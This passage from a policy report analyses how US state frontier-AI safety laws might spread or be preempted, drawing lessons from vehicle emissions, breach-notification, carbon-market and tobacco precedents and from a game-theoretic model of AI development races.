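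State governments that changed hands in the November 2026 elections could therefore matter, though perhaps more for passing stronger laws than for copying the existing ones. Disclosure rules have drawn support from both parties. The Illinois Senate first passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and Michigan's bill has a Republican sponsor. A state that has just moved from Republican to Democratic control would be less exposed to the kind of pressure Utah faced, but its new leaders would still have to decide whether a law that developers already follow was worth their time.

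## How many states did it take in other industries?

One state was enough to start data-breach notification, ten launched a carbon market for power plants, 18 eventually shared vehicle standards, and 46 signed the tobacco settlement. Having more states didn't always bring better results. The vehicle coalition had about 40% of the new-car market and still lost its newest rules when Congress opposed them. All 50 states eventually passed breach laws, but researchers disagree about how much those laws achieved.

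The four industries resemble frontier AI in different ways.

| Industry | Main companies | What can move to escape a state's rule | Where the harm falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Under 20 large carmakers, four truck makers | Factories, but not customers | Smog nearby, greenhouse gases everywhere |
| Personal data | Many thousands | Servers, but not customers | On the people whose data leaks |
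| Power plants | Plant owners in each state | Electricity generation | Everywhere |
| Cigarettes | Four with about 97% of sales | Sales, to cheaper brands | On smokers and state health budgets |
| Frontier AI | Five to eight | Training, but not customers | Possibly everywhere |

### Vehicles: a coalition that needed federal permission

The Clean Air Act stops states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but since 1967 California has been able to ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. No other state can, because only California had such standards before March 30, 1966. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds a specific defect, for example that California doesn't need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) counts more than 100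 requests, of which the EPA had denied only one.

In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards under Section 177 of the Clean Air Act. These states don't need the EPA's approval, but they must copy California's standards exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, the federal one and California's. No similar rule requires state AI laws to be identical.

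The coalition of states using California's vehicle standards grew slowly. New York first applied them to 1993 models and Massachusetts to 1995 models, according to *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022) by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which writes the standards. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. Together with California, they had 39.7% of new car and light-truck registrations. California alone had 11.0% of sales in CARB's table.

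As the coalition grew, carmakers had less reason to build a second version of a car. They could sell the less strict version in 89% of the national market when California acted alone, but in only about 60% with the whole coalition. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that many companies have been willing to make all their vehicles comply. If lawmakers are right that California, New York and Illinois make up 40% of the US AI market, those three states already match the 18 states' share of the vehicle market. But AI developers can sell the same model worldwide, so most of their market is still outside the three states.

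Carmakers also made agreements directly with California. In July 2019, as the first Trump administration prepared to freeze federal standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed to keep cutting greenhouse gas emissions from all the cars they sold nationwide. Courthouse News put their share of US sales at nearly 30%. According to CARB's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*, the companies got five years to make cuts that the Obama-era standards had required in four, and extra credit for electric vehicles. In return, they agreed not to challenge California's programs. In August 2020, California completed separate agreements with each of the four companies and Volvo, which had since joined, according to CARB's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars*. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation but ended it without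 action, according to Reuters' *Defying Trump, California locks in vehicle emission deals with major automakers* (2020).

Truck makers promised more in 2023, when four companies with about 99% of the US heavy-truck market agreed to meet California's rules in the state even if courts found that California had no authority to impose them. The agreement covered a much larger share of its market than the carmakers' deal, but all four companies turned against it after Congress revoked the waivers in 2025. They told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that the agreement was unenforceable and promised never to sign another with such a clause, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025). They also sued California, and a court has barred the state from enforcing the agreement while the case continues, according to CCJ's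 *OEMs win first round of CARB's Clean Truck lawsuit*. FreightWaves reports that California is suing the companies for going back on the deal.

Cost probably explains part of the difference. The carmakers had negotiated an easier schedule, while the truck rules required sales of electric trucks. These cost two to three times as much as diesel trucks, according to industry testimony cited by the FTC. The carmakers' deal was also tested less severely, because a friendlier administration took office within months of the final agreements.

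The revocation covered three waivers, including the one for California's plan to phase out new gasoline-powered cars by 2035. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent agency rules through a fast procedure that avoids a Senate filibuster. Both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had said the procedure didn't apply to waivers. California and ten other states sued, and their case was still pending in June 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

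That month the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, some granted as long ago as 2009, and in July it sent two more. In September a federal judge granted California a preliminary injunction in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, and the EPA has appealed, as Goldberg (2026) reports in *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*. California's older standards remain in force for now.

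Some of California's partner states delayed or paused their rules before any court had ruled. Vermont's governor delayed the electric vehicle requirements in May 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Vermont’s Governor Delays Electric Car Mandates, Part of State’s Climate Plan*. Washington State paused parts of its rules on June 6, six days before the president signed the revocation, and later extended the pause to a year in total, according to the Washington Department of Ecology. The number of states that adopt an expensive rule can therefore overstate how many will keep enforcing it under pressure.

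State AI laws are more secure in one respect, because they don't depend on a waiver that Congress could cancel. Congress would have to pass a law to displace them, which senators could normally filibuster.

A state that adopts California's vehicle standards gets cleaner air in its own cities, while a copy of California's AI law adds little. AI also changes faster than cars. A carmaker can plan new models around two years' notice, but an AI rule with the same delay would miss every AI model that developers released in the meantime.

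### Data breaches: one state and a scandal

Data-breach notification laws spread without a coalition or special federal permission. California's *SB 1386* (2002) required any business operating in the state to tell Californians if someone had probably obtained their unencrypted personal data. It took effect in July 2003, and no other state had copied it by the start of 2005.

In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal data, announced that criminals had obtained records on about 145,000 people by posing as legitimate businesses. At first it notified only the 35,000 who lived in California. Attorneys general in other states then demanded that it notify their residents too. *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (Bingisser, 2008) says that 38 of them wrote to the company, while *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2005) mentions a coalition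 of 19. ChoicePoint gave in and notified everyone, using California's law as its guide, according to Claims Journal (2007).

The other states had no notification laws to enforce, and Bingisser attributes ChoicePoint's decision to public relations. Notifying only Californians had been easy and cheap, but the company couldn't stick to that once 110,000 other people knew it had not notified them. The same could happen to an AI developer that gave a safeguard only to one state's residents, if people found out.

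After the scandal, states copied the law quickly. Arkansas was first, in March 2005, and 22 states passed laws that year, according to Roll Call's *What's a data breach?* (2015). Bingisser counted 36 states with such laws by October 2006. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) counted 45 by the end of 2009. The last two, Alabama and South Dakota, followed in 2018, according to National Law Review. The total reached 36 states just over three years after California's law took effect, and all fifty almost 12 years after that.

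State breach notification laws differed in whom they covered and when they required notice. Georgia's covered data brokers like ChoicePoint but not companies that collected data for their own use, and Oklahoma's originally covered only state agencies. Some states required notice whenever an outsider acquired the data, while others required it only if harm was likely. A company with customers in many states had to check each law, because its duty to notify depended on where the affected people lived.

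Frontier AI laws have started to spread faster than breach notification laws did. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about three months after California enacted SB 53, whereas the first state to copy California's breach law took two and a half years. But other states had a clear reason to copy the breach law, since California's law gave their residents no right to a notice. Incident reporting is the AI duty most like breach notification, because the reports California receives are confidential and officials in other states, such as Ohio, have no right to see them. Incident reporting may therefore be the AI duty that most states have reason to copy, especially after a serious accident.

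Even after many states had acted, it was hard to tell how well the breach laws worked. Romanosky and colleagues compared identity-theft reports in states that adopted laws at different times between 2002 and 2009, allowing for lasting differences among states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1%. But *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* compared states before and after adoption and found no decrease in the number or size of breaches.

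Both findings could be right. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit even if companies don't improve their security. Breach counts are also hard to interpret, because notification laws make companies disclose breaches they would otherwise have hidden. AI incident reports will have the same problem, since their number could rise because developers are reporting more or because their models are behaving worse.

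The content of the laws seems to matter more than their number. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared identity-theft rates in adopting states with weighted combinations of other states that had followed similar trends. It found that basic disclosure duties had small effects, while requiring companies to notify state regulators had larger effects. If AI follows the same pattern, incident reports to officials may matter more than published frameworks.

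Thousands of businesses hold personal data, though, so having many enforcers is valuable there, but a single well-staffed state office could plausibly watch all five to eight large frontier AI developers.

### Power plants: half of the cut moved next door

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market for power plants, mostly in the Northeast. Seven states agreed on a plan in 2005, and ten were taking part when trading began in 2009. The states limit total emissions and sell permits at auction. A plant that burns fossil fuel must have a permit for every ton of carbon dioxide it emits.

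Power-plant emissions in the region fell by about half between 2005 and 2020, but RGGI caused only part of this. Natural gas became cheaper and replaced coal, and the 2008 recession reduced demand for electricity. The first cap was so far above actual emissions that permits sold for about $2 a ton, until the states cut the cap by 45% in 2014.

Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff (2015) used data from 48 states to separate RGGI's effect on emissions from the effects of fuel prices, economic conditions and other policies. They concluded that emissions in the RGGI states would have been about 24% higher without the program. That figure covers only emissions inside the region, so it also counts any pollution that moved outside the region as a saving.

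Some power generation did move out of the RGGI states. RGGI charges power plants in member states but not electricity imported from elsewhere, so a utility in New York can avoid the permit cost by buying more power from Pennsylvania. A second study, Fell and Maniloff (2018), compared how heavily plants ran before and after the program began, in member states, in nearby states and farther away. Coal plants in the member states ran less, and gas plants nearby ran more. The increase in emissions outside the region offset about half of the cut inside it.

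RGGI's own monitoring reports use a simpler method, comparing electricity imports and the associated emissions with their 2006 to 2008 averages. This can show whether imports have risen, but it can't separate the effect of the carbon market from that of cheaper gas.

An eleventh member could therefore help a lot or very little, depending on its position in the electricity grid. Pennsylvania would have been especially valuable because it exports so much power, but courts blocked it from joining and it gave up in 2025. Membership has also changed with state politics. New Jersey left under a new governor after 2011 and returned in 2020. Virginia joined in 2021 and left after 2023, also under a new governor.

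For AI, the lesson applies mainly to rules about data centers, since current frontier laws cover a developer wherever it trains its models. Developers would move more slowly than electricity, because a data center takes a year or more to build, but they could choose from more places.

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative could still be worthwhile if it lost half of its benefit to emissions moving to non-member states, but a rule against releasing dangerous models could fail if a single developer it didn't cover released one.

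The states had a local reason to join even though climate change is a global problem. The permit auctions have raised billions of dollars, which members have spent on things like energy efficiency and help with electricity bills. States get no comparable reward from passing AI laws.

### Tobacco: states and companies bound each other

In 1997 the big cigarette makers and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a national tobacco settlement that needed Congress to enact it, but the bill failed in the Senate in June 1998. Five months later, 46 states signed a contract with the four largest companies, which had about 97% of US cigarette sales. The other four states had already settled separately.

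The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on marketing, including bans on billboards and cartoon characters. In return, the states dropped their lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. Under a minimum participation clause, the main payments could begin once the settlement was final in 80% of the states.

The companies quickly raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, so manufacturers outside the settlement could undercut them. The contract dealt with this in two ways.

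The first was a payment adjustment. If the participating companies lost more than two percentage points of market share, and independent economists found that the settlement was a significant cause, the companies' annual payment fell by 3% for each additional point. For example, if their combined share fell from 99% to 92%, five of the seven lost points would count, so the payment would fall by 15%. But a state could keep its full payment if it passed a law to protect the participating companies from being undercut and enforced it diligently. States that hadn't done so then absorbed its part of the reduction.

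That law, the second protection, required every cigarette maker either to join the settlement or to put money in escrow, where it was held in case the state later won a claim against the company. The deposit was about 19 cents a pack in 1999 and rose to about 38 cents by 2007, before adjustment for inflation. A company could recover the money after 25 years if no state had claimed it, but couldn't use it to cut prices in the meantime. All 46 states passed such a law.

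The first version had a loophole. A company could recover any part of its deposit that exceeded the state's share of what the company would have paid nationally as a member of the settlement. If a company sold cigarettes in only one state, and that state was entitled to 2% of the settlement money, the company could get back 98% of its deposit.

Small manufacturers took advantage of this, and the share of companies outside the settlement grew from under 1% in 1997 to roughly 8% in 2003. States then closed the loophole and banned brands whose makers had neither joined nor paid. Disputes over enforcement lasted much longer, and arbitrators did not decide until 2013 that six states had failed to enforce their laws diligently in 2003. If a similar dispute under an AI agreement took ten years to settle, the models at issue would be long obsolete.

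States and AI developers could copy the basic design. The largest developers might agree to safety practices and annual payments, and participating states might require deposits from any developer that stayed out. A state that didn't enforce the deposits would risk losing its share of the payments, so even Wyoming would have a reason to take part. Having only a few leading developers should make such a contract easier to negotiate, as having only a few leading cigarette companies did.

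The states would need something to offer AI developers in return. Cigarette makers wanted to end lawsuits from dozens of states, but AI developers don't yet face a threat on that scale. California's suit against OpenAI might be the start of one if other states brought similar cases.

Collecting the deposits would also be harder. In most states, cigarette distributors attach a tax stamp to each pack, so officials can count the packs and refuse stamps for banned brands. A developer that gives away its model's weights has no comparable sales to count. A state could ban cloud companies from offering models from developers that had neither joined nor paid, but people could still run downloaded copies on their own computers.

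Even if states collected every deposit, an escrow law would suit some AI rules better than others. The tobacco escrow laws had to keep cigarette makers outside the settlement from gaining a price advantage, and they didn't limit how many cigarettes anyone could sell. A similar charge could work for audits or safety testing, where a developer's main reason to stay out is to save money. It wouldn't enforce a limit on the pace of AI development, because a rich developer could pay the deposit and exceed the limit.

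The payments could also give states mixed motives. Tobacco payments fall with cigarette sales, so a state that relies on the money loses revenue when its residents stop smoking. A state that received a share of AI developers' sales might likewise hesitate to delay a profitable model.

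## Can Congress, the President or the courts undo state rules?

Congress can undo state rules with a single statute. The president can't undo them alone, and has relied so far on lawsuits, letters and threats to withhold money. Courts could strike down parts of the state laws. The disclosure rules now in force are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than to the better-known challenge based on interstate commerce.

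### What would a federal statute displace?

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can write preemption into a statute, as it did when it barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, an example from Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). A court can also infer preemption, for instance when a company can't obey both the state and federal laws.

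In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote the amendment that removed it (Butler 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). But eight months later she proposed her own preemption bill, with protections for children and creators (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

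Later House proposals covered less. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that this would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". In July the two sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, or transparency about catastrophic risk.

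Those three areas include most of what California, New York and Illinois require. A state might argue that a law already in force isn't "new", but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. The table applies the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) to rules that states have or might want.

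| State rule | Would it survive Section 9 as introduced? |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and model reports | No |
| Outside audits | No |
| Incident reports | No |
| Approval from an outside body before release | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably |
| A ban on releasing dangerous models | Possibly |
| Protection of minors | Yes |
| Consumer protection and other general laws | Yes |
| Rules for the state's own AI purchases | Yes |

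The bill would displace mild state rules more clearly than severe ones. A ban on releasing a model isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule, so it falls outside the three areas. A court might still infer that Congress wanted only the federal government to stop a model, since another section lets the secretary of commerce do so in an emergency. But that section excludes only other federal officials from using this power and doesn't mention the states.

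The protection for general laws matters even for states without a frontier law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, sued OpenAI in October 2026 with claims that often resembled earlier ones against Meta. Section 9 would probably not block such cases to the extent that they rest on ordinary consumer law.

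The bill would also give states something in return. It would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state has done, and fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day. Any state's attorney general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the rules, so Wyoming could do both without passing its own law. The bill would also cover some startups that the state laws miss, because it would count a company as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue.

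The bill's timing is a weakness because Section 9 has no delayed start, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill overall but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

### What changes under a federal floor?

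On November 19, Trahan released an outline that changes the clause to floor preemption, under which a federal minimum overrides weaker state rules but leaves stronger ones in force. For example, a five-day federal deadline for reporting an incident would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. A single state could therefore still raise the standard in the three areas, which no number of states could do under the July version.

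Some comparisons would be harder. If a state demanded a more detailed framework but imposed smaller fines, somebody would have to decide whether its rules were stronger or weaker overall. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this problem. As of late November, Trahan hadn't released the full text, which might resolve it.

Lau and colleagues say Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a package could be ready for a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

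Broad preemption will be harder to pass in the new Congress, but a federal floor still won't be easy. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. To pass a floor, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. The White House's March 2026 framework called for preempting burdensome state laws and opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI, so President Trump might well refuse to sign a bill that did roughly the opposite. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

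Congress seems unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. A Utah legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate debated federal preemption of state AI rules in Washington on December 1, and none of them predicted such a law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### Why can't the president do it alone?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he threatened to cut some broadband money for states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

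An executive order instructs federal officials, not state legislatures, and it can't override a state law unless the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power. The Justice Department's task force therefore has to persuade a judge to block a state law. It can argue that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is otherwise illegal, according to the memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The argument that a state law conflicts with federal rules is weak here because Congress has written almost no rules for frontier AI.

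In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's AI act where they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. An agency can sometimes displace state law through a regulation, but only with power that Congress gave it, and a policy statement isn't a regulation.

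The broadband threat puts more immediate pressure on states. The program is worth $42.5 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), though the order covers only money for purposes other than building networks. California and New York each spend more than $200 billion a year, so they can afford to lose some of their broadband money. A small state with many homes that lack broadband might decide that an AI law isn't worth the risk, especially if the law would only copy rules that developers already follow. The threat could therefore do more to prevent a fourth or fifth law than to undo the first three. It is also legally doubtful, because the Constitution leaves the conditions on federal grants mainly to Congress, and the Senate removed a moratorium that would have used federal funding in much the same way.

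The Justice Department has acted in at least two cases, neither of them about frontier safety. The first concerned Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which covered AI that helps make decisions about things like jobs and health care. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the department joined two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images, as described in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It doesn't seem to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December. (A second Justice Department task force, which Dille (2026) describes in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, coordinates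 enforcement involving AI and has a different job.)

The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without a court ruling. On May 14, the governor signed a weaker law, based mainly on notices, to replace the original act. The state had already postponed that act, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. But a lawsuit can add to the pressure on legislators who already have doubts.

Political pressure can also backfire. Doug Fiefia's Utah AI bill failed after the White House opposed it. In June, he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He now plans to bring the bill back.

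### Can a state change how developers build a model everywhere?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long held that this power also limits what states can do when Congress hasn't acted, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause. Courts mainly use it to stop states from favoring their own businesses. The three frontier laws don't do that, and SB 53 burdens Californian companies most.

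Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court strikes down even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. xAI argued that Colorado's law fails this test and, more broadly, that the state was regulating conduct elsewhere. xAI said the law would apply to any system that affected even one Coloradan and might force the company to retrain its Grok model for the whole country, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The Justice Department's own complaint relied only on equal protection.

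The Supreme Court had already rejected most of the broader argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. All nine justices agreed that a state law isn't automatically or almost automatically invalid just because it changes how businesses operate in other states.

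The producers also lost on the Pike test, but only by five votes to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Some justices thought judges can't weigh costs to farmers against the treatment of pigs. Others thought the producers hadn't shown a large enough burden on interstate commerce. Six justices still wanted courts to apply the test in cases like this, so a company with better evidence of harm could win.

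If California required developers to remove certain virology papers from their training data, a developer would have to train a separate model for California, use the restricted model everywhere or leave the state. That is a heavier burden than the pork producers faced, because a pork producer can keep some barns for California and leave the others unchanged. But the state would have a stronger reason for its rule, since protecting residents from an engineered disease is a more traditional aim than protecting pigs in Iowa.

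Under the Pike test, courts count only local benefits, which puts catastrophic risk rules at a disadvantage. If a California rule made everyone in the country safer, a court would weigh the whole national burden against the benefit to Californians, who are about 12% of Americans. Large states therefore have a legal advantage as well as a commercial one, since Wyoming, with less than 0.2% of Americans, would have a much weaker case for the same rule.

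*Ross* gives the most protection to state laws about what companies sell inside the state. A California ban on releasing a dangerous model anywhere would protect Californians better than a ban on offering it to them, but if the developer was in Texas, the broader ban would regulate transactions with no connection to California. The Court left in place an older decision against a law that regulated such out-of-state transactions.

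None of this threatens the three current laws much, because their main burden is paperwork, which costs a developer much less than retraining a model.

### Can a state make a developer describe its risks?

Free speech is a bigger problem for these laws, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use, and the result often depends on which one applies. Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say, and few laws survive it. Commercial speech gets a middle standard, which requires the state to show that it hasn't demanded more than necessary. The easiest standard to meet applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures, and most laws that qualify for it survive.

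California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, is the first big test for AI. xAI sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models, but applied the middle standard of review and warned that xAI might still win. The appeal judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case at a hearing on November 18, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026).

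Nine days earlier, the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, issued a climate disclosure decision that may be more relevant to SB 53. It let California require big companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it found that California probably couldn't make them report on their climate-related financial risks, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains. Those reports called for predictions and subjective judgments, so the court treated them as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

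SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. An incident report mostly describes what happened. A safety framework describes the company's own policies, and Sokhansanj and Arnold note that an earlier Ninth Circuit panel seemed willing to let states require the disclosure of existing policies. A summary of a catastrophic risk assessment looks more vulnerable, because estimating whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires a prediction. California could reply that the estimate concerns the safety of the developer's own product, while climate risk reports cover how the weather and future policy might affect a business. That distinction seems reasonable, but no court has ruled on it for AI.

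Extra states help here because a Ninth Circuit ruling would bind courts in California but not in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits. If California could no longer require risk summaries, developers would still have to write them for the other two states. A Supreme Court ruling against the requirement would remove that protection, and it could also endanger the FRONTIER Act, since the First Amendment binds Congress too.

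A single developer can challenge a state law in court. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, but a rival could still sue to block it, and xAI has already gone to court against AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota. If xAI won a broad ruling against compelled risk disclosures, other developers would no longer have to make them either.

### How much does a patchwork cost?

The industry's main argument for preemption is that companies can't sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, says what matters is whether the country has a harmonized approach. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Even a company willing to comply with everything would need lawyers to track all these bills and laws, which small companies are less able to afford than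 Google is.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He reasons that businesses would adopt AI faster without state laws, which would raise productivity and incomes, and therefore tax revenue. Each step depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and most of the $600 billion would disappear if state laws barely slow adoption.

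The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and most state AI bills have nothing to do with frontier safety. If eight large developers each spent $100 million a year complying with frontier laws, which is surely an overestimate, the total over nine years would be $7.2 billion. Compliance costs aren't the same as lost tax revenue, but the comparison suggests that frontier laws can account for only a small part of CCIA's figure.

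The three frontier laws cost less to comply with because their definitions match, and even Utah's failed bill used California's thresholds and 15-day reporting deadline. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the most expensive duties, so the worry about small businesses applies mostly to other laws.

Schruers's best example of a real conflict comes from child safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do it. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve this problem, because Section 9 leaves the protection of minors to the states.

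The patchwork argument could still become stronger for frontier AI. If each of ten states required an annual audit by an auditor it had approved, a developer might need ten audits of the same framework. The states could avoid this by accepting one another's audits.

### Do more state laws make preemption likelier?

As states pass more AI laws, the industry has more to complain about, but more officials also have a reason to resist federal preemption. So far the resistance seems to have grown faster. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state laws. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI without preempting the states, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). The leading House proposals have shrunk from a ten-year moratorium to a three-year freeze, then to preemption on three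 subjects, and now to a federal floor that states can exceed. The Democratic victories in November probably explain the last change better than the number of state laws does, but the first two changes came before the election.

Most of the 42 states have no frontier law, so legislators will defend the power to pass one even if they haven't used it. But officials who run a program have more to lose. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced a new AI unit on November 17 to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other laws. Once New York has hired lawyers and started investigations, a federal law that ended their work would meet more opposition than one that blocked a bill that hadn't passed.

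Twenty-one states could block a Senate bill to override their laws if both senators from each state defended its law, because 41 senators can sustain a filibuster. Blocking a budget bill like the one in 2025, which needs only a simple majority, would take 26 states. Neither number is a guarantee, because senators often put their party ahead of their state government. California's vehicle coalition had 18 states, and Congress still revoked California's waivers through a procedure that avoided the filibuster.

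The content of state laws probably affects the chances of federal preemption more than their number does. A fourth state that copies California's law makes preemption harder to pass, because it adds defenders of state rules without adding much to developers' costs. If that state writes its own definitions and deadlines instead, it still adds defenders but also gives the industry a better argument for preemption. That risk is worth taking for new duties that make people safer, as audits might, but not for different wording of the same duty.

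## How many developers must join an agreement to slow down?

An agreement can delay the frontier by a given number of months only if it includes every developer less than that many months behind the leader. The leading US companies together could probably delay it by six months to a year, but a longer delay would require Chinese developers too. The effect of an agreement to limit pace therefore depends more on how far behind the most advanced non-member is than on how many developers join.

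### Why do racing developers cut corners?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

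A team's choice depends partly on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, enmity is *e*, and skill varies evenly between 0 and *m*. No team knows anyone's skill, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*m*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *xse*/*m*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has only made its own AI riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by *x*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *m*/(*en*). Every team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

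The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and skill between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Disaster risk if no team knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams because each one is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. If an agreement made four of five developers act as a single team, there would be two teams, and the risk in the first column would fall from 60% to zero. An agreement between just two of the five would cut it to 50%. Trust also lowers the risk, which is 20% in the first column for five teams with an enmity of 0.5.

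However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only unskilled teams cut corners, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be unskilled.

A more surprising result is that knowing about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up just enough safety to stay ahead.

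Armstrong and colleagues deliberately kept the model simple. Every team feels the same enmity toward every other, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. The model also doesn't represent time. A team can skimp on precautions but can't stop work for six months, so the model can't show how much delay an agreement would cause.

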